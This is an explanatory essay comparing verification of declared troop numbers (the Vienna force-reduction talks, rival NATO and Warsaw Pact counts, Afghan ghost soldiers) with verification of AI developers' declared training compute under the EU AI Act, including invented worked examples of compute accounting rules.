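# Checking declared troop numbers and declared AI compute without the power to block

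## Who reports, who checks, and what the checker may do

States tell other governments, and sometimes an international organisation, how many soldiers they have. Companies that build large AI models have begun to tell governments how much computing they used for training, and some also declare how many specialised chips they own or what their models can do. Such a figure or inventory is a declaration. The state or company that makes it is the reporting party, and the outside organisation or group of other states that tests it is the checking body.

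In both fields, the reporting party holds the evidence. An army keeps its own rolls and pay records and decides who may enter its barracks. An AI developer keeps its own training logs and either controls access to the data centres it uses or rents space from a company that does. So a checking body that doubts a figure usually has to ask for evidence from the party with the most to lose by handing it over. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that European, American and Chinese initiatives all require developers to report on their own systems, and concludes that such reports do not replace outside oversight.

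### The powers of a checking body

A checking body may have very little power, such as the right to receive a letter once a year, or enough to shut a programme down. The powers below are listed in rising order of the pressure they put on the reporting party.

| Power | With troop numbers | With AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Receive the state's yearly figure | Receive the developer's notification |
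| Question | Ask why a brigade shrank by a third | Ask how the developer reached its estimate |
| Demand documents | Obtain rolls and pay records | Obtain training logs and chip invoices |
| Visit | Count people at a base | Count chips at a data centre |
| Publish | Say openly that the figure and the evidence disagree | Do the same for a model or a data centre |
| Refer | Report the state to a body that can impose sanctions | Report the developer to an authority that can fine it |
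| Block | Refuse the figure with binding effect, or forbid the deployment | Refuse the figure with binding effect, or stop the training run |

Existing bodies hold different combinations of these powers. A research institute can publish freely but has no right to visit sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material, can inspect sites, and its Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot close a plant. In 1993 it asked North Korea for access to two additional sites because the country's first declaration did not match the inspectors' findings. North Korea did not grant access, and the Board reported it to the Security Council, which was the last step the agency had the power to take.

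A checking body "without a veto" lacks the power in the last row but may hold all the others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes an arrangement that would include a veto. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing would verify the notification before giving the developer access to their machines. A failed check would stop the training, whereas without a veto it can continue while the checking body is still preparing its questions.

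The reporting party can also hold a veto, which is easily confused with the checker's. A state may refuse a visit, as North Korea did, or a company may admit evaluators on condition that it approves what they publish. Taking away the checker's power to block does not give the reporting party a power to refuse. A treaty can still oblige a state to admit inspectors who have no authority over its army. For finding out whether a declared number is true, that right of entry probably matters more than a power to block.

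Reporting parties have honest reasons to refuse a checker's request. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is sharpest when even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a false declaration, but the checker should still take it into account.

### Correctness and completeness

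Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness (whether what a party declared is true) and its completeness (whether the party declared everything it should have). In a report to its Board, the IAEA (2013) describes a right and an obligation to verify both, to provide credible assurance that a state is not diverting declared material and has no undeclared nuclear activities.

For about two decades the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In 1991 they uncovered a clandestine nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, with undeclared material and activities that their routine inspections had never been set up to look for. Even if the records at a declared site are in perfect order, there may be undeclared material or activities elsewhere.

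Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the declaration lists what to check. If a state declares 4,000 soldiers at a base, a visitor can go there and count them. Finding one undeclared brigade would prove the declaration incomplete, but no number of satisfactory visits to declared bases can prove that no such brigade exists. The IAEA has acknowledged in its Bulletin that it cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, and a state with something to hide is the least likely to cooperate.

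The same distinction applies to AI compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) treat checking declared amounts and detecting undeclared training runs as separate problems that need different methods. They expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new legal powers or international agreements.

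### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most familiar type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Developers link thousands of these chips, normally inside one data centre, into a cluster that can work on a single task.

Training is the most important task here. It sets a model's parameters, the many adjustable numbers it contains, by having the model make predictions about data and correcting its errors. The longest stage is usually pre-training, on a huge and varied body of text or other material. Shorter stages (fine-tuning on chosen examples, or learning from human ratings) then shape what the model does with its general knowledge. Answering requests once the model is in use, called inference, also takes computing.

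Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, the chip's speed is the speedometer reading.

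An invented example gives the scale. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the run achieves 40% of that peak. (Engineers call this share the utilisation; chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.) Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

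An outsider can look up a chip's peak speed in the manufacturer's specifications, but the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation all come from the developer.

### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act bases a reporting duty on this total. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because of this presumption, the provider (the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name) must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks to society at large, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

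Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. The duty can therefore arise before the model exists. Because developers reserve computing well in advance, the Commission expects them, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring the compute it actually uses. A provider above the threshold reports the figure to two significant digits, for instance 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it calculated it, including any approximations.

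Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission, but not to wait for an answer before it trains. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to show this. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a model that nobody notified if it becomes aware of one. These decisions are binding, and the Commission can also inspect and fine, so it is not a pure case of a checking body without a veto. But the procedure starts from the provider's own figure, and the power to designate unreported models helps with completeness only to the extent that the Commission can find out about such models in some other way.

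Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission enforces them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these duties.

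### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators care about what a model can do, but they count FLOP because capability is much harder to write into a rule. The European Commission judged it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities and tasks that would identify a general-purpose model. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data into one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. Erben and colleagues add that the number is available before training begins, that outsiders can in principle check it without seeing how the model works, and that it tracks spending, so a threshold applies to the developers with the most money.

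Solid evidence supports the choice. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls as training compute rises. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs show lower error. Practical abilities follow compute less closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

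The link has since weakened, partly because methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that pace had held from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, to October 2026, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as much. A developer could then reach it without the threshold requiring them to notify anyone.

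Developers have also moved effort away from pre-training. Erben and colleagues report an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute after pre-training, to improve the model's reasoning. They also point to models such as OpenAI's o1, which perform better by using more compute while they answer. A count of training FLOP leaves out the compute used to answer. They say that even an accurate count only weakly predicts average performance over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task.

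Whether to lower or raise the threshold is disputed. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because an authority can examine only a limited number of models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". Even if a checking body confirmed a declared total to the second digit, it would still know only roughly what the model can do, so declarations about capability need a separate test.

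### How a declared figure comes to be wrong

When the two sides' figures disagree, they have often counted different things and neither has lied, so an inspector who arrives expecting a lie will waste the visit. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whereas the AI Act also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁴ for those other activities is under the European threshold by the common convention, but over it by the Act's rule, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. Troop counts differ in the same way when only one side includes reservists, cadets or border guards.

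Honest mistakes are common too. Army rolls lag behind deaths, desertions and discharges. In the 10,000-chip example, if the engineers assume 40% utilisation but the true figure is 30%, they calculate a total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10²⁵.

Whether a party that deliberately misreports a figure will overstate or understate it depends on what the figure is used for. A ceiling gives the party a reason to understate. This applies to limits on military personnel, such as those that states in Europe and North America declared under the CFE-1A agreement of 1992, and to compute thresholds that trigger burdensome duties. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own firms.

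Payment per soldier encourages overstatement. An officer who keeps dead or invented soldiers on the payroll can pocket their wages, and a government that receives foreign aid based on the size of its army has little reason to remove those names. An AI company looking for investors also gains from announcing a large cluster.

The same organisation can have reasons both to overstate and to understate a figure. A defence ministry may want to give its treaty partners a low troop total while its own commanders report inflated numbers to it. A developer may describe enormous computing resources to investors and a modest training run to a regulator, and both statements may be true, because clusters also serve customers and run experiments. A checking body that knows who first asked for a figure, and what depended on it, has at least some idea whether the figure is more likely to be too high or too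 low.

A developer can also report its figure accurately but rearrange the training so that less of the training counts. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition a regulator fixes creates an incentive to design around it. Comparing the declared total with the training logs would not expose this, because the two would agree.

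## Agreeing what is to be counted

A counting rule defines which people, chips or operations count toward a total. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, argued over such rules and over troop numbers for most of a fifteen-year negotiation.

### The troop figures in the Vienna talks

In 1973 the two alliances opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), meant to shrink the armies facing each other in Central Europe. The West wanted both sides to come down to the same number of men, so the larger force would have to cut more. The East wanted both to cut by the same percentage, which would preserve the existing ratio.

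In 1976 the East presented figures for its own forces in Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The figures were well below the American estimate. According to the CIA briefing *Soviet Conventional Forces and the Military Balance in Europe* (1976), the Soviets had never before presented such figures in an arms control negotiation.

| | Ground troops | Air force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact, as the East declared it | 805,000 | 182,300 | 987,300 |
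| Pact, by the US estimate | 950,000 | 200,000 | 1,150,000 |
| NATO, as the CIA gave it | 791,000 | 193,000 | 984,000 |

By the East's figures, the two alliances were within 3,300 men of each other, whereas the American estimate put the Pact 166,000 ahead. This discrepancy mattered because the West proposed a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops. NATO would have had to withdraw 91,000 men to reach it. The Pact would have had to withdraw 250,000 by the American estimate, but only 105,000 by its own declaration.

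The CIA's analysts were persuaded that the East had left out some active-duty soldiers, and they believed it had compiled the data to support its claim that parity already existed. They also reported that the East had argued in earlier sessions for excluding part of its forces, because its soldiers did jobs for which Western armies hired civilians, such as cooking, typing and technical work. This argument is fair if the aim is to compare fighting strength, but poor if the treaty limits men in uniform, because an army can arm those soldiers too.

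Both explanations could be true, because a party may choose a defensible rule precisely for the total it produces. A checker could not tell from the total alone which explanation applied. A list of the excluded posts would help. If the cooks, typists and technicians added up to about 145,000, the ground-force dispute was about definitions, but if they came to 30,000, about 115,000 soldiers would still be unexplained.

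The CIA expected a discussion of counting methods to reveal a real disparity, but the West first had to present updated figures of its own. The West also had troops it could not count, because France refused to let its allies include the 60,000 it kept in West Germany.

The American estimate was also less certain than it looked. Hill (1983) acknowledged in *MBFR Options*, a paper sent to the White House, that US intelligence had no direct means of counting men. Analysts worked out which Eastern units existed and then estimated how many people served in each from fragmentary evidence. They had low confidence in their figures for non-combat elements, which made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces. If the share was similar in 1976, that quarter came to some 237,000 men, more than the disputed difference. Most cooks and typists would have been in these non-combat elements, so the two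 sides disagreed most about the troops for whom the Western evidence was weakest.

The West insisted that both sides agree on the number of Eastern troops before anyone signed a treaty. This amounted to a veto on the declared figure, and by 1983 the two sides had neither an agreed number nor a treaty. After a National Security Council meeting on 18 May that year, the US president authorised a private approach to Moscow. The United States would consider postponing agreement on the number if the Soviets accepted verifiable reductions to parity.

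The Soviets replied in July that the American preconditions would only prolong the deadlock, but they were willing to consider more verification than the East had offered in its June draft treaty, as long as verification did not become an end in itself. The draft allowed some form of on-site inspection and observers at permanent entry and exit points, but all except one of its measures would begin only after the reductions were complete.

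Hill's paper gave the White House three ways to respond. The United States could keep demanding agreed data first. It could sign a treaty, let each side inspect the other's forces, and start reductions only if the inspections led to an agreed figure. Or it could begin with a verified withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops and settle the data afterwards, while all parties promised not to add forces.

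Inspecting first would have replaced what the paper called "assertions and counter-assertions about numbers" with random samples of Eastern units. Officials expected the samples to provide useful evidence, though not absolute proof. Withdrawing first would have shown the public some progress, but if the data never came, sending the 13,000 Americans back might have been politically impossible. The officials thought the Soviets would probably reject either plan.

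The 1983 idea is still the better model for a checker that cannot block anything. Under it, the parties agree on access and inspectors establish the number, whereas the older demand required agreement on a number that nobody had a way to establish. MBFR ended without a result, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* attributed much of the failure to disputes over definitions and wording.

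### Two counts of the same armies

As NATO and the Warsaw Pact prepared for new talks covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, each published a count of both sides' forces. NATO's appeared in November 1988, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* described what that count left out. The Pact replied with its own count on 30 January 1989, which Bulgaria's ambassador then circulated at the United Nations (Strezov, 1989, in *Letter from the Permanent Representative of Bulgaria to the Secretary-General*).

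| | NATO's count: Pact | NATO's count: NATO | Pact's count: Pact | Pact's count: NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,876 | 7,130 |
| Personnel | 3,090,000 | 2,213,593 | 3,573,100 | 3,660,200 |

The Pact declared almost 8,000 more tanks than NATO said it had, because the two sides counted different things. NATO counted only main battle tanks, the heavy type, and left out land weapons in storage because it could not count those on the Pact's side. The Pact counted tanks of every type, including those in depots.

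The wider counting rule raised the Pact's tank total by 15% and NATO's by 87%. This cut the Pact's advantage from about 3.1:1 to about 1.9:1, even though the Pact had declared more tanks than anyone had accused it of owning. The high figure suited the Pact, though a checker might take it as a sign of candour.

Totals could differ even when two sources used the same label. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London also published figures for main battle tanks in 1988. It gave the Pact 53,000 and NATO 22,200, nearly 5,800 more than NATO's count of its own tanks. NATO warned that its definitions and counting rules could differ from those used for other Western figures.

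The counting rule mattered even more for artillery. NATO counted guns of 100 millimetres and above, while the Pact counted those of 75 and above. NATO owned many guns between those calibres, as the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* pointed out, so the Pact's lead fell from 3 to 1 under NATO's rule to about 1.25 to 1 under the Pact's.

In the Pact's own table, which side leads in aircraft depends on which aircraft are counted. The Pact leads slightly in tactical combat aircraft as a whole, but NATO leads by 4,075 to 2,783 in attack aircraft. That narrower category omits, among others, 1,829 Pact interceptors that the table describes as unusable against ground targets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, NATO argued that most interceptors could support ground troops, and that Soviet pilots spent 5% to 10% of their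 training time practising ground attack. An inspector could confirm that a fighter carries bombs, but the parties would have to decide whether a rule should classify it by its main job or by what it could do.

The personnel figures are the most instructive because the Pact broke them down by service, so anyone can recalculate them. The Pact counted naval forces, 338,000 of its own and 685,000 of NATO's. Without them, a NATO lead of 87,000 becomes a Pact lead of 260,000. NATO's totals, as the newspaper noted, excluded air force personnel as well as sailors. Removing air forces and air defence troops too brings the Pact's figure for NATO down to 2.36 million, within about 6% of NATO's own 2.21 million, so the two sides barely disagreed about the size of NATO's armies.

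The two sides' figures for the Pact's armies did differ. The same subtraction leaves 2.26 million troops in the Pact's own count, against 3.09 million in NATO's estimate. If NATO's analysts counted the Pact's 550,500 air defence troops as ground forces, that would explain all but about 280,000 of the 830,000 difference. Some of the rest may be military construction workers, border guards and interior ministry troops, all of whom the Pact left out. A checker would ask about those groups next, and would have reason to suspect only the difference that remained unexplained.

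Without an agreement on what is to be counted, people can easily compare unlike things. Air Force Magazine's *We Say/They Say* (1989), a chart that drew on a US Defense Department publication, put NATO's and the Warsaw Pact's personnel totals in one row labelled "ground forces", although the Pact's total included sailors and airmen.

How much each side had to destroy or withdraw would also have depended on which count was used. NATO wanted both alliances to reduce their tanks to 95% of NATO's existing level. The Pact would have had to remove 44 tanks for every one that NATO removed on NATO's figures, or 20 on the Pact's. American officials still found the Pact's numbers "in the right ballpark", and wanted limits on equipment because it is easier to verify than manpower.

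The British government told Parliament in February 1989 that the alliances would have to agree common definitions and counting rules, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. By November NATO had proposed a formal exchange of data as part of a treaty, but no exchange had taken place. The CFE-1A agreement of 1992 set out the categories of personnel that states had to declare.

### What enters a total of training compute

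The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to "cumulative" training compute. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles, extends this to activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. That still leaves plenty to argue about, because developers do several kinds of computing on the way to a finished model:

- They start training runs that fail, or that they abandon for a better design.
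- They have another model write synthetic data, which is artificial text or other material for the new model to learn from.
- They use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". It may learn from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word, known as soft labels.
- They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.
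- They fine-tune the model, sometimes repeatedly and sometimes after release.

Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that contributes directly to the parameters of the model the developer finally deploys. In doubtful cases, they would count computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs specific to that model, which depend on the model's current state.

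The second question matters most for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues illustrate it with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A rule that counted only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Their rule counts the games too, because the games depended on how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

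By the same reasoning, they leave out ordinary synthetic data. A developer can reuse it for other models, much like text written by people, and an auditor would struggle to work out which model had produced it. They also leave out discarded runs, which they see as contributing more to general knowledge than to any one model. When a teacher model that is no longer changing guides a new model, they count the compute used for that guidance but not the compute used to train the teacher. They still list distillation as an unsolved accounting problem.

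Their rule on synthetic data conflicts with the AI Act. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts towards training. A European checker therefore can't simply adopt the two questions and ignore the recital.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computing used to develop a model, including abandoned branches and the training of any teacher model it learned from, rather than only the computing used to train the finished model. Like Erben and colleagues, they expect developers to design around a narrow rule. They cite DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That sum did not include training the model from which, they say, V3 had learned by distillation.

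The proposed rules allow two exemptions. The first covers models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, partly because nobody may know how much computing went into them. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released recently, for instance in the previous six months, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. The second covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.

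Erben and colleagues advise against that second exemption, because safety work is hard to separate from capability work and often helps it. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would make developers justify each exemption in a report that others can audit. Erben and colleagues' position seems better for a checker with little power, because an exemption that depends on the developer's purpose is harder to test than one that depends on what the machines did.

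In their remaining principles, Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact data are unavailable and call for regular updates to the rules. They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching between data written by people, which is expensive but needs no computing, and machine-made data, which is cheap but needs a lot. They would require an itemised report that shows each estimate and exemption. A checker could use this report whichever rule applied, by adding up the items differently.

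### One model on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a developer uses the following amounts of compute on one model. The figures are invented and given in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the European threshold is 10. The narrow rule counts only the operations that train the final model.

| Item | Amount | Narrow rule | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
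| Updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Soft labels from the teacher | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Synthetic data from another model | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Training the teacher | 3.5 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Discarded runs | 2.5 | – | – | 2.5 |
| Total | 16.4 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 16.4 |

The developer can truthfully declare 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though an outsider who counts the whole project would truthfully report 1.6 × 10²⁵. The second figure is two and a half times the first and falls on the other side of the threshold. If the teacher had been another company's free, open model, Casper and colleagues would subtract the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train it, which would still leave 1.29 × 10²⁵.

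Adding the compute for synthetic data to Erben and colleagues' total, as recital 111 suggests, brings the model to 10.4, just over the threshold. But they propose that developers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Synthetic data accounts for 19% of the 10.4, so a developer could apparently certify it as minor and return to 8.4, unless the authority asked for it. Erben and colleagues defend the margin as roughly equal to the uncertainty in the estimates and small beside thresholds that differ by factors of ten. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but close to it the margin determines whether the developer has to notify anyone.

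The broad rule leaves developers fewer ways to rearrange their work, but it makes completeness harder to check. Under the narrow rule, most of the evidence is in the records of a single training project. The broad rule also requires the checker to find out whether the developer has listed all its abandoned runs, and an outsider would hardly notice if one were missing. There is no clean way to count some items, such as basic research that later helps several models.

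### What to settle before looking at any number

A reporting party that knows its total can pick the rule that suits it, so the checker should have the rule in writing before the party submits a figure. The Vienna dispute, the rival tallies and the compute proposals suggest these questions:

1. What will the number decide? A count of fighting strength may leave out army cooks, but a ceiling on men in uniform should include them. A compute total that stands in for capability has to include reinforcement learning.
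2. Which borderline cases are in? The parties should name them: border guards, light tanks, abandoned runs, synthetic data. "Active forces" or "cumulative compute" is too vague to settle a dispute.
3. Does the rule classify things by their present use or by what they could do? NATO and the Pact gave different answers for interceptors.
4. Whose forces or computing count, and where? France's troops in West Germany raised this question, and so does a teacher model that belongs to another company.
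5. What date or period does the figure cover? The Pact published in January 1989, but its figures described 1 July 1988. For a model, the parties need to fix when development starts and whether fine-tuning after release adds to the old total or begins a new one.
6. How much may the reporting party estimate or leave out as minor, and does that allowance still apply close to a limit?
7. Will the party break the total down far enough for someone else to recalculate it under another rule? The Pact's table of services allowed this for its personnel, and a developer's itemised report would allow it for compute.
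8. What could the checker see or obtain that would show the figure to be wrong? If the answer is nothing, the parties should choose something else to count.

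## Testing a figure against the reporting party's own records

A soldier's name should be on his unit's attendance sheet, in the army's personnel database and on the payroll. A training run is also recorded in more than one way, because engineers record how much text the model has processed and the data centre logs how long its chips ran. A checking body that can only demand documents can still compare these records. Comparing two or more estimates of one quantity, made by different methods, is called a concordance test.

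Checking a figure against the reporting party's own records takes less effort than any other test, because nobody has to travel and the party only hands over records it already keeps. If the records disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, that is evidence only to the extent that they have independent sources, since two files that a clerk copied from the same sheet will match even if the sheet is wrong.

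### Afghan soldiers on paper

For years the United States paid much of the wage bill for Afghanistan's army and police. The amount depended partly on how many serving personnel the Afghan ministries reported. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that the US Congress created in 2008, audited those numbers. It could visit units, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it could not stop a payment. The American military command in Kabul controlled the money and could cut the ministries' funding as a penalty.

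SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015) traces how the figures came about:

1. Soldiers signed a roster each day, at least in principle, and the unit's commander reported who was present.
2. Once a month the unit sent its attendance data to corps headquarters, by hand or by email.
3. Staff there calculated each soldier's pay by hand, deducted for absences and sent payment requests to the finance ministry's provincial office.
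4. The ministry sent the money to one of four banks, which paid it into the soldiers' accounts.
5. Corps headquarters also added up its soldiers and sent the total to the defence ministry, which passed it to the Americans.

The payroll and the declared troop count came from the same attendance sheet. A commander who invented twenty soldiers would have raised both totals by twenty, so comparing them would not have revealed the false entries.

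SIGAR found no sign that anyone above the unit commander supervised the daily count. Soldiers had signed the rosters at the units it visited in Balkh and Kabul, but the Herat roster had only check marks, apparently all made by one person. The US command pointed out that soldiers who cannot write may need check marks, which is a fair explanation but doesn't make the roster better evidence.

The command itself tested very little. One adviser who had to confirm the army's figures compared them with the previous month's and relied on his own unwritten sense of each unit's size. The command had also accepted every police total from the interior ministry without question for a year, according to SIGAR's *Afghan National Police* (2015).

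### Matching names across files

Comparing names is a stronger test than comparing totals, because a real person should appear under the same identification number in every file. The two audits report several such comparisons, made by SIGAR, the US command or the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which ran the fund that paid the police.

| Records compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Police personnel database against payroll system, December 2013 | More than 50,000 personnel records had no match |
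| Police payroll records checked for valid identification numbers, May 2014 | About 89,000 records, or 60%, lacked an accurate number |
| Police identity cards against serving police, February 2014 | About 300,000 cards for fewer than 157,000 police |
| Army payroll against authorised posts, February 2013 | 61 people drew pay without holding an authorised post |
| Army and air force personnel whom SIGAR met against the personnel database | 103 of 134 people matched |

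The 50,000 in the first row may include real policemen, because the database could not separate serving police from those who had left, and a single mistyped digit was enough to break a match. An honest police force with careless clerks would have produced much the same result as a corrupt one. Bad record-keeping helps hide fraud because the checker can't tell which of many thousands of mismatches to investigate with a visit.

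The test in the last row is limited in a different way, because it cannot find ghost soldiers, who exist only in the records. SIGAR started from people it had met and looked for their records, so the 31 failures were real people it could not match to a record. To find ghost soldiers, the checker has to start from the list and look for the people.

SIGAR checked provincial records for a police logistics unit in Herat against a headcount and the payroll system. The records listed 73 members, but the auditors met only 35. Local officials had been given advance notice to assemble everyone, and they described those 35 as the whole unit. Nine of the 73 names were missing from the payroll system, so at least 29 people were on the payroll whom the auditors never saw. The records may have been out of date, or somebody may have been collecting the extra wages, and the documents alone were not enough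 to determine which.

UNDP's contractor had to check that the police on the payroll existed, but on at least three occasions it drew its sample only from those present on the day. This weakened the test, because police who existed only on the payroll could not be sampled. SIGAR calculated that if the contractor did this everywhere, it may have raised the share of police it verified from 59% to as much as 84%.

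Neither audit estimates how many ghosts there were in total. The police audit defined a ghost as a fictional employee whose salary an accomplice collects. This excluded real policemen who stayed at home on full pay and people who impersonated a colleague. Some false entries also had a humane motive. US defence officials said in 2008 that dead soldiers might stay on the army's payroll so that their families would receive money in place of an official death benefit. SIGAR's later review of twenty years in Afghanistan, quoted in The Tribune's *US report Afghan army beset with corruption ghost soldiers*, concluded that the shortage of American staff to verify attendance had let corrupt officials add non-existent people to the payroll. This finding does not show how common the practice was.

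### When enrolment replaced commanders' reports

In 2016 the US command commissioned the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, software to hold personnel records, attendance and pay in one place. Recruits had to supply bank details and biometric data, such as fingerprints, before they could draw a salary. According to Small Wars Journal's *SIGAR's 44th Quarterly Report to Congress* (2019), the declared strength of the army and police changed in 2019 from the number their units reported as on hand to the number enrolled in this system.

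South Asia Terrorism Portal's *ANDSF is at the lowest level it has been* gives SIGAR's total of 272,465 people on 25 May 2019, 41,777 fewer than about a year earlier. Since the previous quarter, the army had shrunk by roughly 10,000 and the police by roughly 25,000. The inspector general of the US aid agency, USAID OIG (2019), put the July total lower, at 253,850. The command told SIGAR (2019) that the new figures were its most accurate count so far.

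The news report *Afghanistan Loses 42,000 Troops in Crackdown on 'Ghost Soldiers'* (2019) attributes much, but not all, of the decline to the new method, so the 42,000 can't all be counted as ghosts. Some soldiers had presumably died, deserted or gone home during the year, and others were serving but not yet in the system.

Payments to people outside the system indicate roughly how large that last group was. In September 2019 the command paid $32.4 million for ten months' wages of defence ministry personnel who were not enrolled, according to SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022). Two months later it budgeted an average of $487.79 per person for two months' pay. At that rate, the $32.4 million would have paid about 13,000 people, more than the army's fall in strength over the quarter. Perhaps most of the soldiers dropped from the army's total were real.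 But the command could not establish whether the money reached the intended people, so some of the 13,000 may also have been ghosts.

The new database also had errors. SIGAR examined 175,195 records and found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and another 1,009 invalid ones. Two people were listed as born in 1900, and one was listed as joining the force in 2050. In the payroll reports for July to September 2019, 220 of 2,157 unit entries referred to units that were not on the official list. The contract required an electronic link to the separate biometric database, but there was none, and 7,714 reference numbers in the pay records did not appear there. US defence officials agreed that the strength figures were unreliable.

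Even so, enrolment was a better basis than the old reports. A commander can write down a name without help, but to enrol a ghost properly he needs a living person to provide the biometric data. Enrolment can't show whether that person is still serving six months later, so the system relied on attendance data that Afghan officials entered, much as before.

The records could also become inaccurate after the payroll left the system. US defence officials told SIGAR that the finance ministry could change payment data without American consent, and that the changes were "really undetectable as long as the bottom line funding numbers remained the same".

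### Two ways to calculate training compute

An AI developer can calculate its training compute from the model or from the machines. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority ask for both figures and compare them.

The parameter-based method adds up the calculations that the model needed. Developers divide training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the model first makes a prediction, and this takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token,

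training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Other models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the model, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but activates 40 billion per token, a checker who used the full 600 billion would overstate the compute fifteen-fold and might accuse an honest developer.

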